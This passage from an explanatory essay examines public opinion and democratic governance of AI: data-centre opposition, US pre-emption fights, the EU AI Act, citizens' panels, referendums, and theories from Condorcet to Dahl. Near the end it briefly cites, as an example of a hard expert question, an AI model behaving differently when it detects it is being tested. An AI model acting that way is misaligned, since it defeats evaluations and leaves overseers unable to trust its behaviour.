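The second piece of evidence is that people who use AI a lot think better of it than others do, but are apparently little more willing to live near a data centre. In the summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60 and 64 per cent respectively.

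AI still matters to some opponents of data centres. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to a data centre than those who expected harm. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, many people were also less keen to ban local data centres if guardrails were promised. Some people evidently want to use data centres as leverage over AI or the companies that build it.

An experiment could separate the motives. Researchers would describe the same building to everyone but randomly vary whether it trained AI models or stored hospital records, and whether the developer guaranteed that household electricity bills would not rise. Ruth, the bookkeeper in Ohio, might drop her objection if she had that guarantee, while her neighbour might oppose the AI building whatever the developer guaranteed.

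Why people oppose data centres makes little difference to AI companies in the short run, because a cap on power limits their computing capacity either way, but it matters a great deal for what politicians should conclude. If most people are worried about electricity bills, a company could win them over by paying for its own power supply, and opposition to data centres would then do nothing to make AI models safer.

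### Who gets to write the rules?

States have passed many more AI laws than Congress. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 bills and 131 new laws for 2025. The two sources may define an AI bill differently, but that can hardly explain a ninefold rise in new laws.

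Pre-emption means that a national law overrides state or local laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so the Trump administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws by other means.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones | The order took effect without a vote in Congress |
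| March 2026 | The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted one |
| June 2026 | A House draft proposed a three-year freeze | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | It asked the public for comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties for the largest developers in three areas | One of its two authors now wants stricter state laws to survive |

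Two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, cover most of this history. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt in November 2025, and *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers the June draft.

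The table shows that veto points can protect what the public wants as well as block it. The obstacles that keep Congress from regulating AI have also kept it from blocking state regulation. The 99–1 vote was not necessarily a response to public opinion, because senators also hear from governors and state legislators, who dislike losing power on any subject.

State lawmakers passed some new AI rules in 2026 and weakened or dropped others. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the CCIA, a tech industry group. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original, but no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, says the new version removes important safety and testing requirements. Federal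 pressure may therefore have changed a state law without overriding it, though Colorado's legislators may also have had their own reasons.

In Utah, the White House helped to stop a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved the bill without dissent, but the White House then told the leader of the state senate that it was "unfixable", and it went no further. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI didn't prevent him from winning.

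In Annenberg's first survey of 2026, 52 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15 per cent wanted the states to, and 33 per cent were unsure. Industry groups could cite this poll in favour of a national law. But someone can want Washington to lead without wanting it to cancel state laws before passing its own, so pollsters would have to ask about that separately.

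Congress could also pass a national law that lets stricter state laws stand. Such a law sets a *floor*, whereas a *ceiling* stops states from going further than Congress. If Congress required incident reports within 30 days and Utah required them within 15, companies in Utah would have 30 days under a ceiling and 15 under a floor. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act, proposed a floor.

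The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules cost small companies most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He cited laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. This is a real problem, and a federal minimum standard that states could exceed would not necessarily solve it. Fiefia replied that states can test different approaches, and that a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to copy the strongest state protections into national law, which would reduce the differences between state rules that companies have to deal with.

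### What can the new Congress pass?

Democrats won both houses but can't pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. The president could then veto the bill, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

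Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for light regulation that both sides can accept. Someone who wants strict rules could be gloomier about the same facts, because Trump can hold out for a weak law, while his opponents need votes from his party to pass a strong one. A spokesman for Leading the Future has already pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes.

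*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, after the summer's AI incidents and in the middle of the campaign. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally requires every senator's consent, so one objection can block the attempt.

Congress has shifted somewhat on AI since the election. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats and Republicans launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Trahan may go ahead with a stricter FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. That would make the bill more attractive to Democrats but harder to get past the Senate and the president. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed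 a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

The strongest bipartisan push in November was for tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. Much of its momentum came from a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Supporters want to add the controls to the yearly defence bill, which Congress is under strong pressure to pass. This route avoids some of the usual points at which a bill can be blocked, but it depends more on finding a suitable bill than on voters' priorities.

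States may respond to voters sooner than the federal government. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more state governments, where neither the Senate's 60-vote rule nor Trump's veto applies. The Justice Department could still challenge laws in those states, and a federal law could limit how strict they can be, if Congress ever passes one.

### Early laws in Europe, none in Britain

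The European Union regulated advanced AI before Britain did, even though EU laws are easier to block, so veto points can't be the whole explanation. An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states, while a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass any law it cares about. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

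Public demand doesn't explain the difference either. The seven-country survey found slightly more support for regulating AI in Britain than in Germany. Before winning a large majority in 2024, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. It could have kept that promise without the opposition's help, so the likelier explanation is that ministers had other priorities and expected to lose few votes by waiting.

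The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out and most people began to think about AI, so the Act must have started with officials' plans rather than widespread public worry. Later events influenced its content, though. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made those models famous.

The EU has since delayed some of the Act's most important duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, reports that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which will apply from December 2026.

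A delay like this is easy when few voters are watching. Companies knew which duties they wanted to postpone, while nearly three-quarters of Germans had never heard of the Act. The new bans, by contrast, deal with a harm that anyone can understand. Europe's experience fits the American research on salience, in that legislators can pass a complicated law without much public pressure but can also postpone it more easily.

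## Can citizens' panels and referendums decide questions about AI?

Recent citizens' panels on AI have given their members days to study the subject, but the panels have only given advice, which their sponsors were free to ignore. A binding referendum does decide a question, but only one that voters can answer with yes or no, and they can vote without having studied it.

### How a panel works

The two best-known kinds of panel both start by selecting people at random. In a deliberative poll, often with several hundred people, participants answer a questionnaire, study and discuss the subject, and then answer the same questions again. The main result is how much their answers changed. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations together.

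An assembly that met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in November 2025 is a typical example. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Random selection: the Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those offered to attend for four days.
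2. Balancing: the organisers chose 40 of the volunteers by a weighted lottery. It gave some volunteers a better chance than others, so that the assembly would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.
3. Information: a professor from the AI Center explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation. Members questioned further experts on the second day.
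4. Discussion: small groups drew up eight sets of issues, which the assembly cut to five.
5. Decision: the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where it had to choose. The organisers edited the wording on a large screen so that everyone could check it.

Participants in a deliberative poll usually also get written briefing materials, and the second questionnaire takes the place of the joint proposals. Since news can change people's minds in the meantime, a careful poll includes a control group, whose members answer the questions without deliberating:

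effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

Suppose support for an AI law rises from 60 to 72 per cent among participants and from 60 to 65 per cent in the control group. Deliberation would then account for 7 of the 12 points.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a poll of this kind from October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in housing and health care. The control groups had 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. With only 52 participants, the Colorado percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points, so they are a rough guide to the state's opinion. Colorado's legislators replaced the law the following year, and it is unclear whether the deliberation played any part.

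### Panels in Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a panel of 60 people while the country held the presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, and chose AI as the subject. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that 1,170 people volunteered in response to 16,200 invitations. The organisers included extra young people, paid each member €320 and arranged child care. Over three weekends, the members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts, discussed themes they had chosen themselves and approved nine messages almost unanimously. One message was that AI should help workers without replacing them.

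The members also answered the same questions at the start and the end. The table gives some of the average scores out of 5, where 5 means complete agreement or trust.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| How far do you trust the European institutions? | 3.5 | 3.4 |
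| Can citizens drawn by lot develop a vision on complex issues? | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The employment score is puzzling because few members can have agreed by the end that AI threatened employment, yet the text they approved lists unemployment, lost pay and shrinking funds for social security among the risks. Perhaps they thought governments could prevent these harms. A minister who saw only the scores would think the panel much more optimistic than its text suggests.

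The organisers may also have influenced the scores. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel and describe it in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The organisers provided no initial briefing, so the demonstrations probably did much to shape members' first idea of AI. More than 40 experts took part, but critical voices from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. When members were quite critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed their choice of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" this. Without a control group or a second panel with different speakers, nobody can tell how much of the new trust came from learning and how much from the choice of speakers.

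Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it appeared to involve the public while building support for policies the EU already had. Their detailed account of the procedure is fairly damning, but their claim that the outcome suited large technology companies is weaker, because the panel's members warned that monopolies in AI could endanger democracy and suggested that a robot tax might pay for training.

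The panel met too late to change the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. Politicians and technology companies debated the panel's report in May 2024, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event*. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU conceded in a press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the Act. The government hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda, which came out in June 2024, but Petit and Oleart suspect that the organisers never meant the panel's work to serve a concrete policy.

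The Swiss assembly made more specific proposals. Its members wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI users and providers, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Like the Belgians, they became more favourable to AI on average, and again there seems to have been no control group. They rated the organisers' neutrality highly, at 9.8 out of 11 for EPFL, but they could not easily have noticed if the organisers had left out relevant information or views.

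In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the assembly's proposals deals directly with this danger, although the preamble asks for limits on AI that makes decisions by itself. Members may have become less afraid, or they may have dropped the subject when they shortened their list of issues. Letting members set the agenda protects them from a manipulative organiser, but a government may then get no advice on the question it finds hardest.

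In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. They asked for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A platform of patient organisations, scientists and industry ran the jury and, like EPFL, could publish recommendations but not enact them.

### Public input to AI companies

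AI companies began experimenting with public input in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recounts how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked about 1,000 people to help write a constitution, or set of principles, for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Both companies kept the right to choose what to adopt.

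Meta worked with Stanford on two forums about chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). By Tech Policy Press' count, 1,500 people from six countries took part, and they accepted many uses of chatbots as long as companies properly informed them. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that chatbot users and non-users held more similar views after deliberating. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to use such input.

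*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a joint forum in November 2025 that involved six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, preferred to use AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an agent's actions before it completed them. Stanford's announcement doesn't give figures for how far opinions moved, or name any product that a company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the discussions had confirmed the importance of what her company was already focusing on.

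Academics and non-profit groups checked the forum's briefing materials for balance. This safeguard matters because whoever writes the briefing can decide which risks participants think about. But one of the groups was the Collective Intelligence Project, and its *Democracy and AI* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among the group's partners. The check would be more reassuring if the companies' strongest critics had also approved the materials.

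CIP also runs the Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people at a time, from dozens of countries, answer questions about AI online. It calls them the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) tested how well the samples match the world's population, using a score based on this formula:

score = 1 − ½ × Σ |sample share − population share|

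The score is 1 minus half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. If women make up 60 per cent of a sample and 50 per cent of the population, the differences are 0.1 for women and 0.1 for men, so the score is 0.9. The Global Dialogues score over 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. No sample of 1,000 could score 1 on that last measure, because there are too many combinations to fill, but a score of 0.34 still means that about two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different groups to match the population.

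The number of participants is also uncertain. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports over 10,000 in the six dialogues of 2025, while *The Global Representativeness Index* counts 7,522 across seven dialogues. CIP may be including people from its other projects.

These doubts affect some striking results, such as the 58 per cent who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. People who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, and agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce high levels of agreement anyway. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations of AI, but it doesn't identify a decision that the dialogues changed.

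### The people who decline

Only 2.5 per cent of the people invited to the Swiss assembly volunteered. Of these volunteers, 49 per cent had a university degree and 7 per cent placed themselves firmly on the political right, compared with 44 and 11 per cent of the survey's respondents. After the lottery, 37.5 per cent of the final members had a degree, a smaller share than among the respondents.

But organisers can correct only for traits they measure and decide to balance. Suppose that 30 per cent of people are very afraid of AI, and that they are twice as likely as everyone else to volunteer. Their share of the volunteers would be:

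(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.46

A lottery balanced by age, sex and education might leave this figure almost unchanged. The bias could also run the other way, if frightened people avoid the subject or assume that nobody will listen to them. Ruth, the bookkeeper, has strong views on AI, but she would probably throw away an invitation for two weekends during tax season. The EPFL AI Center had asked all 734 respondents for their opinion of AI, so it could have balanced the assembly by opinion as well, but this would still have left out more than 6,000 people who never answered the letter.

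### When AI runs the discussion

Deliberation is expensive, so it is tempting to have AI do some of the work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and of a global assembly at over $10 million. The organization's first online pilot, with 1,200 people, cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as such methods.

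However, AI may deter people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 Germans read about tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or keeping the discussion civil. Each person saw a random selection of six tasks, three done by AI and three by humans. When AI did the task, people were less willing to join, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected a worse discussion, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both effects are small. People particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but they didn't mind it checking facts.

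The average conceals a large difference between people who fear AI and people who don't. Each extra point on an index of how risky people thought AI was increased their reluctance to join by 0.13 points. For someone who was two points above the average on this index and typical in other ways, the effect of AI on willingness would be:

−0.30 − (2 × 0.13) = −0.56

It would be only −0.04 for someone two points below the average. A panel run by AI could therefore lose many of the people most worried about AI, and look favourable to the technology before discussion began.

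The Germans only read about AI moderators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that in a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, people who had used an AI mediator were more satisfied with it than with a human one. Experience may well overcome the reluctance, but only among people who agree to take part.

In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment on AI in government, people who read about efficient AI felt less in control than those who read about human officials. On a seven-point scale of lost control, the average was 4.14 for human officials, about 4.5 for efficient AI, and 5.43 when the text added that the government would become dependent on AI. Of the people who read about dependence, 82 per cent scored above the middle of the scale, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about human officials.

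People on a panel might feel the same if AI summarised their views and they couldn't correct the summary. The Belgian organisers tried using AI to transcribe some discussions, but Petit and Oleart report that this was unsuccessful. The Swiss assembly deliberated without AI.

### The power station that never opened

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in the 1970s. When it was ready to start, the government held a binding referendum on a law that would allow it to open. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Turnout was 64 per cent, so roughly a third of eligible voters were enough to stop a plant that had cost billions of schillings.

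The vote kept the building from ever producing nuclear power, and within weeks parliament banned all nuclear power stations. The ban has lasted despite the vote's tiny margin, partly because the Chernobyl accident in 1986 turned more Austrians against nuclear power.

It is less clear what Austrians thought of nuclear power in 1978. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed, and his party increased its majority six months later. The referendum also couldn't protect Austrians from other countries' reactors. In 2000 the Czech Republic started one at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the border, despite Austrian protests. Austria still needed electricity, and some of it came from a new coal-fired plant near Zwentendorf.

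Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power settled much less. It was advisory, and none of the three plans on the ballot won a majority. All three involved giving up nuclear power eventually, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had no plan to vote for. This made the result a poor basis for a policy meant to last thirty years. Parliament then decided to close the last reactor by 2010, but several are still running.

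The closest thing in AI to the Zwentendorf nuclear plant is a data centre, and American towns have already voted to restrict those. A vote to ban superintelligence would be much harder to enforce, because voters can't see what a company is training inside a data centre. A national ban also wouldn't stop a foreign company from building the system, and the dangers could cross a border more easily than radiation from the Temelín plant. The ballot paper would also have to define superintelligence, and the definition could be outdated before the vote.

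The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has no national referendums. About half of the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, but Congress could pre-empt any AI law they passed. In Switzerland, by contrast, 100,000 citizens can force a binding national vote on changing the constitution. In 2005 Swiss voters used this power to ban growing genetically modified crops for five years, and parliament has since extended the ban several times. A temporary ban seems better suited to AI than a permanent one, because voters or legislators can reconsider it when they know more.

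A panel's recommendation can also lead to a binding referendum. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in a referendum the next year two-thirds of voters agreed to remove it. Ireland may also hold an assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee proposed one in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and repeated the proposal in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Ireland holds referendums to change its constitution, and most AI laws would not require such a change, so the members would probably advise politicians instead, as the Belgians did.

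## Should the public decide on technology that could endanger everyone?

The public has a strong claim to decide how much danger it will accept from AI, but a weaker claim to judge how dangerous a particular system is. However, these questions are hard to answer separately. Political theorists faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, and many of today's arguments about AI resemble theirs.

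### Risks that nobody agreed to

A surgeon needs her patient's consent even for an operation she is sure would help him. If the warnings about superintelligence are right, the companies trying to build it are exposing everyone to a risk of death without asking them. People could reasonably object even if the system turned out to be harmless, just as they could object to a neighbour who fired a gun over their house and hit nothing. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* argues that the morality of a risk depends on the probability and size of the harm, and also on who exposes whom and whether the exposed person knew and agreed.

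Society could not function if every risk needed everyone's consent, because each person would then have a veto. One resident could stop a factory that thousands of others needed. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, adds that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit groups well. Engineers, unlike surgeons, often can't identify everyone they put at risk. Consent also gives people no part in drawing up the options, only the chance to accept or refuse a proposal.

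A right not to be harmed doesn't settle the question either. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to drive in a way that has a one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is one in a billion. According to *Risk Ethics*, nobody has found a credible way to work out where the limit lies.

The entry describes two principles that can conflict. On the collectivist principle, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh it, whoever receives them. On the individualist principle, the benefits to each exposed person must outweigh the risk to that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and would otherwise prevent 20 million early deaths through better medicine. On average it would kill 8 million people and save almost 20 million, so a collectivist who counted only these lives would build it.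 But a healthy young woman might have only a one-in-5,000 chance of needing the new medicine, which is lower than her one-in-1,000 chance of being killed. An individualist would say her objection is enough to stop the project.

A majority vote is a compromise between these principles. Nobody gets a veto, but the people who want to impose the risk have to persuade most of the others. It is still only a substitute for consent, since the people who lose the vote bear the risk too.

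### A say for everyone affected

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Fung and Gray illustrate the idea in *The All-Affected Principle* with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the countries with worse storms would seem to deserve some influence over the project.

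The principle has awkward consequences. Dahl repeated a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts such consequences and argues that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that only his version is coherent, but objects that it can no longer show where one democracy should end and the next begin, which is what people wanted the principle for. If people's interests entitle them to a say, it is also unclear why everyone should have an equal say, since a person with more at stake could claim more votes.

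That second objection is weaker when the danger is extinction, because everyone could lose their life. It becomes stronger if the vote also covers AI's benefits or its effects on jobs, which are spread much less equally. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak before a decision is made and a duty on the decision-maker to review the decision's effects on outsiders. An AI company could owe people abroad either of these without a worldwide vote.

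### Can many voters beat a few experts?

Consent and the all-affected principle support public control even if the public makes poor decisions. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports it because the public might make good ones. The theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their chances of being right are independent, then the more people vote, the more likely the majority is to be right. For 1,001 voters who are each right with probability 0.55, one adds up the chances of every result with at least 501 correct votes:

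P = Σ (from k = 501 to 1,001) C(1,001, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(1,001 − k) ≈ 0.999

Here C(1,001, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 1,001. The table shows how the result depends on group size.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter has a 0.55 chance | Majority is right if each voter has a 0.45 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
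| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In a large group, the share of people who are right will be close to each person's chance of being right. If that chance is 55 per cent, the majority will very likely be right, and if it is 45 per cent, the majority will very likely be wrong. Large groups therefore magnify their members' tendency to be right or wrong.

The assumption of independence is the least realistic part. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same misleading article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such common causes usually make voters right together and wrong together. Suppose that the available evidence is good on three-quarters of questions, where each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, and misleading on the rest, where each has a 0.4 chance. The average is still 0.55:

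0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

But a majority of 1,001 voters would now be right almost every time the evidence was good and almost never when it was misleading. Overall, it would be right about 75 per cent of the time instead of 99.9 per cent, which is still much better than one voter's 55 per cent. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the more modest conclusion that, under plausible assumptions, larger groups are more reliable but even enormous ones are fallible.

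A popular commentator can do more damage. Suppose she also has a 0.55 chance of being right, and each of the other voters has a 20 per cent chance of following her. When she is wrong, each of them has a 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 chance of being right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong too. The electorate is then no more reliable than the commentator. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a very large group stays reliable only if the chance of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's own chance of being right. This limit is about 9 per cent when p = 0.55.

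Voters deciding about AI would probably share several errors. Many take cues from the same politicians, and most expect slower progress than experts do. Experts can share errors too, particularly if they trained together and rely on the same companies for data. If five experts were each right 80 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But if they all trusted the same faulty safety test, consulting five would be little better than consulting one.

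Dietrich and Spiekermann defend discussion among voters because it can make each person more likely to be right, even though it makes their votes less independent. This is a point in favour of citizens' panels, as long as the evidence they receive isn't one-sided.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer. Whether a system has a dangerous flaw is a question of fact, but whether a one-in-a-million risk is worth a cure for Alzheimer's disease depends on what people value. Some philosophers think the second question has a correct answer too. If it doesn't, a vote can show only what most people want.

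### Brennan's objection to ignorant voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to have important decisions forced on them by incompetent decision-makers. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his face, nobody would think the man had a duty to accept the verdict, and Brennan sees an election decided by ignorant voters in much the same way. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

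Surveys about AI give him some support. Most people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, for example, didn't know how chatbots work. His argument also starts from the same concern as the argument from consent. If Ruth may object to a company endangering her, she may presumably also object to her neighbours endangering her by voting carelessly.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who later debated Brennan in a joint book, replies that a group's competence depends on more than that of its members. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she draws on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. Landemore argues that since nobody can know in advance which problems a country will face or whose knowledge it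 will need, the safest course is to include everyone. She has since proposed giving real legislative power to assemblies chosen by lottery, whose members would have more time than voters to learn about the issues.

Her reply works better for some questions about AI than for others. A call-centre worker or the mother of a lonely teenager may notice a harm that no engineer has thought of. But Hong and Page assume that everyone in the group has some skill at the problem and can recognise a better solution. Few people could do that for the question of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

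Brennan's remedy has its own problems. Whoever wrote the knowledge test would gain a good deal of power, and the people who passed would probably be richer and better educated than the rest. The test also would not detect the financial interest that AI specialists have in many decisions about AI.

### What Dahl learned from nuclear weapons

Dahl's book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) is the closest earlier treatment of this question. Guardianship is Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern. Nuclear weapons seem to be the strongest case for guardianship, since few subjects are as complicated and none has worse consequences if things go wrong.

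In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, and the problem worried him for decades. Little had changed by 1974, when President Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, millions of people would be dead. Van Buuren notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that Nixon was right, because US presidents have sole legal authority to start a nuclear war.

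Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a Spanish-language lecture taken from the book, distinguishes two kinds of competence that guardians would need. Technical competence means knowing how the world works, for example how far a missile will fly. Moral competence means judging well what is worth doing. Physicists and generals know far more about missiles than other people do, but Dahl sees no reason to think they are better judges of whether to destroy an enemy's city in retaliation for the destruction of one of their own. He adds that their training might even dull their moral sense.

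Experts also lose much of their advantage when they have to choose between uncertain outcomes. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people if nothing is done. One programme would certainly save 200. Another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. This reversal is as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.

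Nuclear experts sometimes failed even in their own field. In the 1970s the United States put several separately targeted warheads on each missile. Many critics, relying largely on common sense, correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. In 1982 the centre that was supposed to warn of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. An official who looked after the "football", the locked case of launch codes kept near the president, later wrote that no president in his time had been updated on its contents or could open it.

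These stories show that secretive experts make foolish mistakes, but not that voters would have made fewer. Most voters had never heard of the case or its combination lock. Dahl concludes that experts should advise on policy and carry it out under democratic control. He distinguishes delegated authority, which people can take back, from guardianship, in which they give up authority permanently and could recover it only by revolution.

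Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice* rejects Dahl's view that the people are no less competent than an elite in moral matters, on the grounds that some people inevitably have more of the virtues that governing requires. That may well be true of individuals, but it supports guardianship only if there is a reliable way to find those people and remove them if they go bad. Dahl argues that no regime has ever had one.

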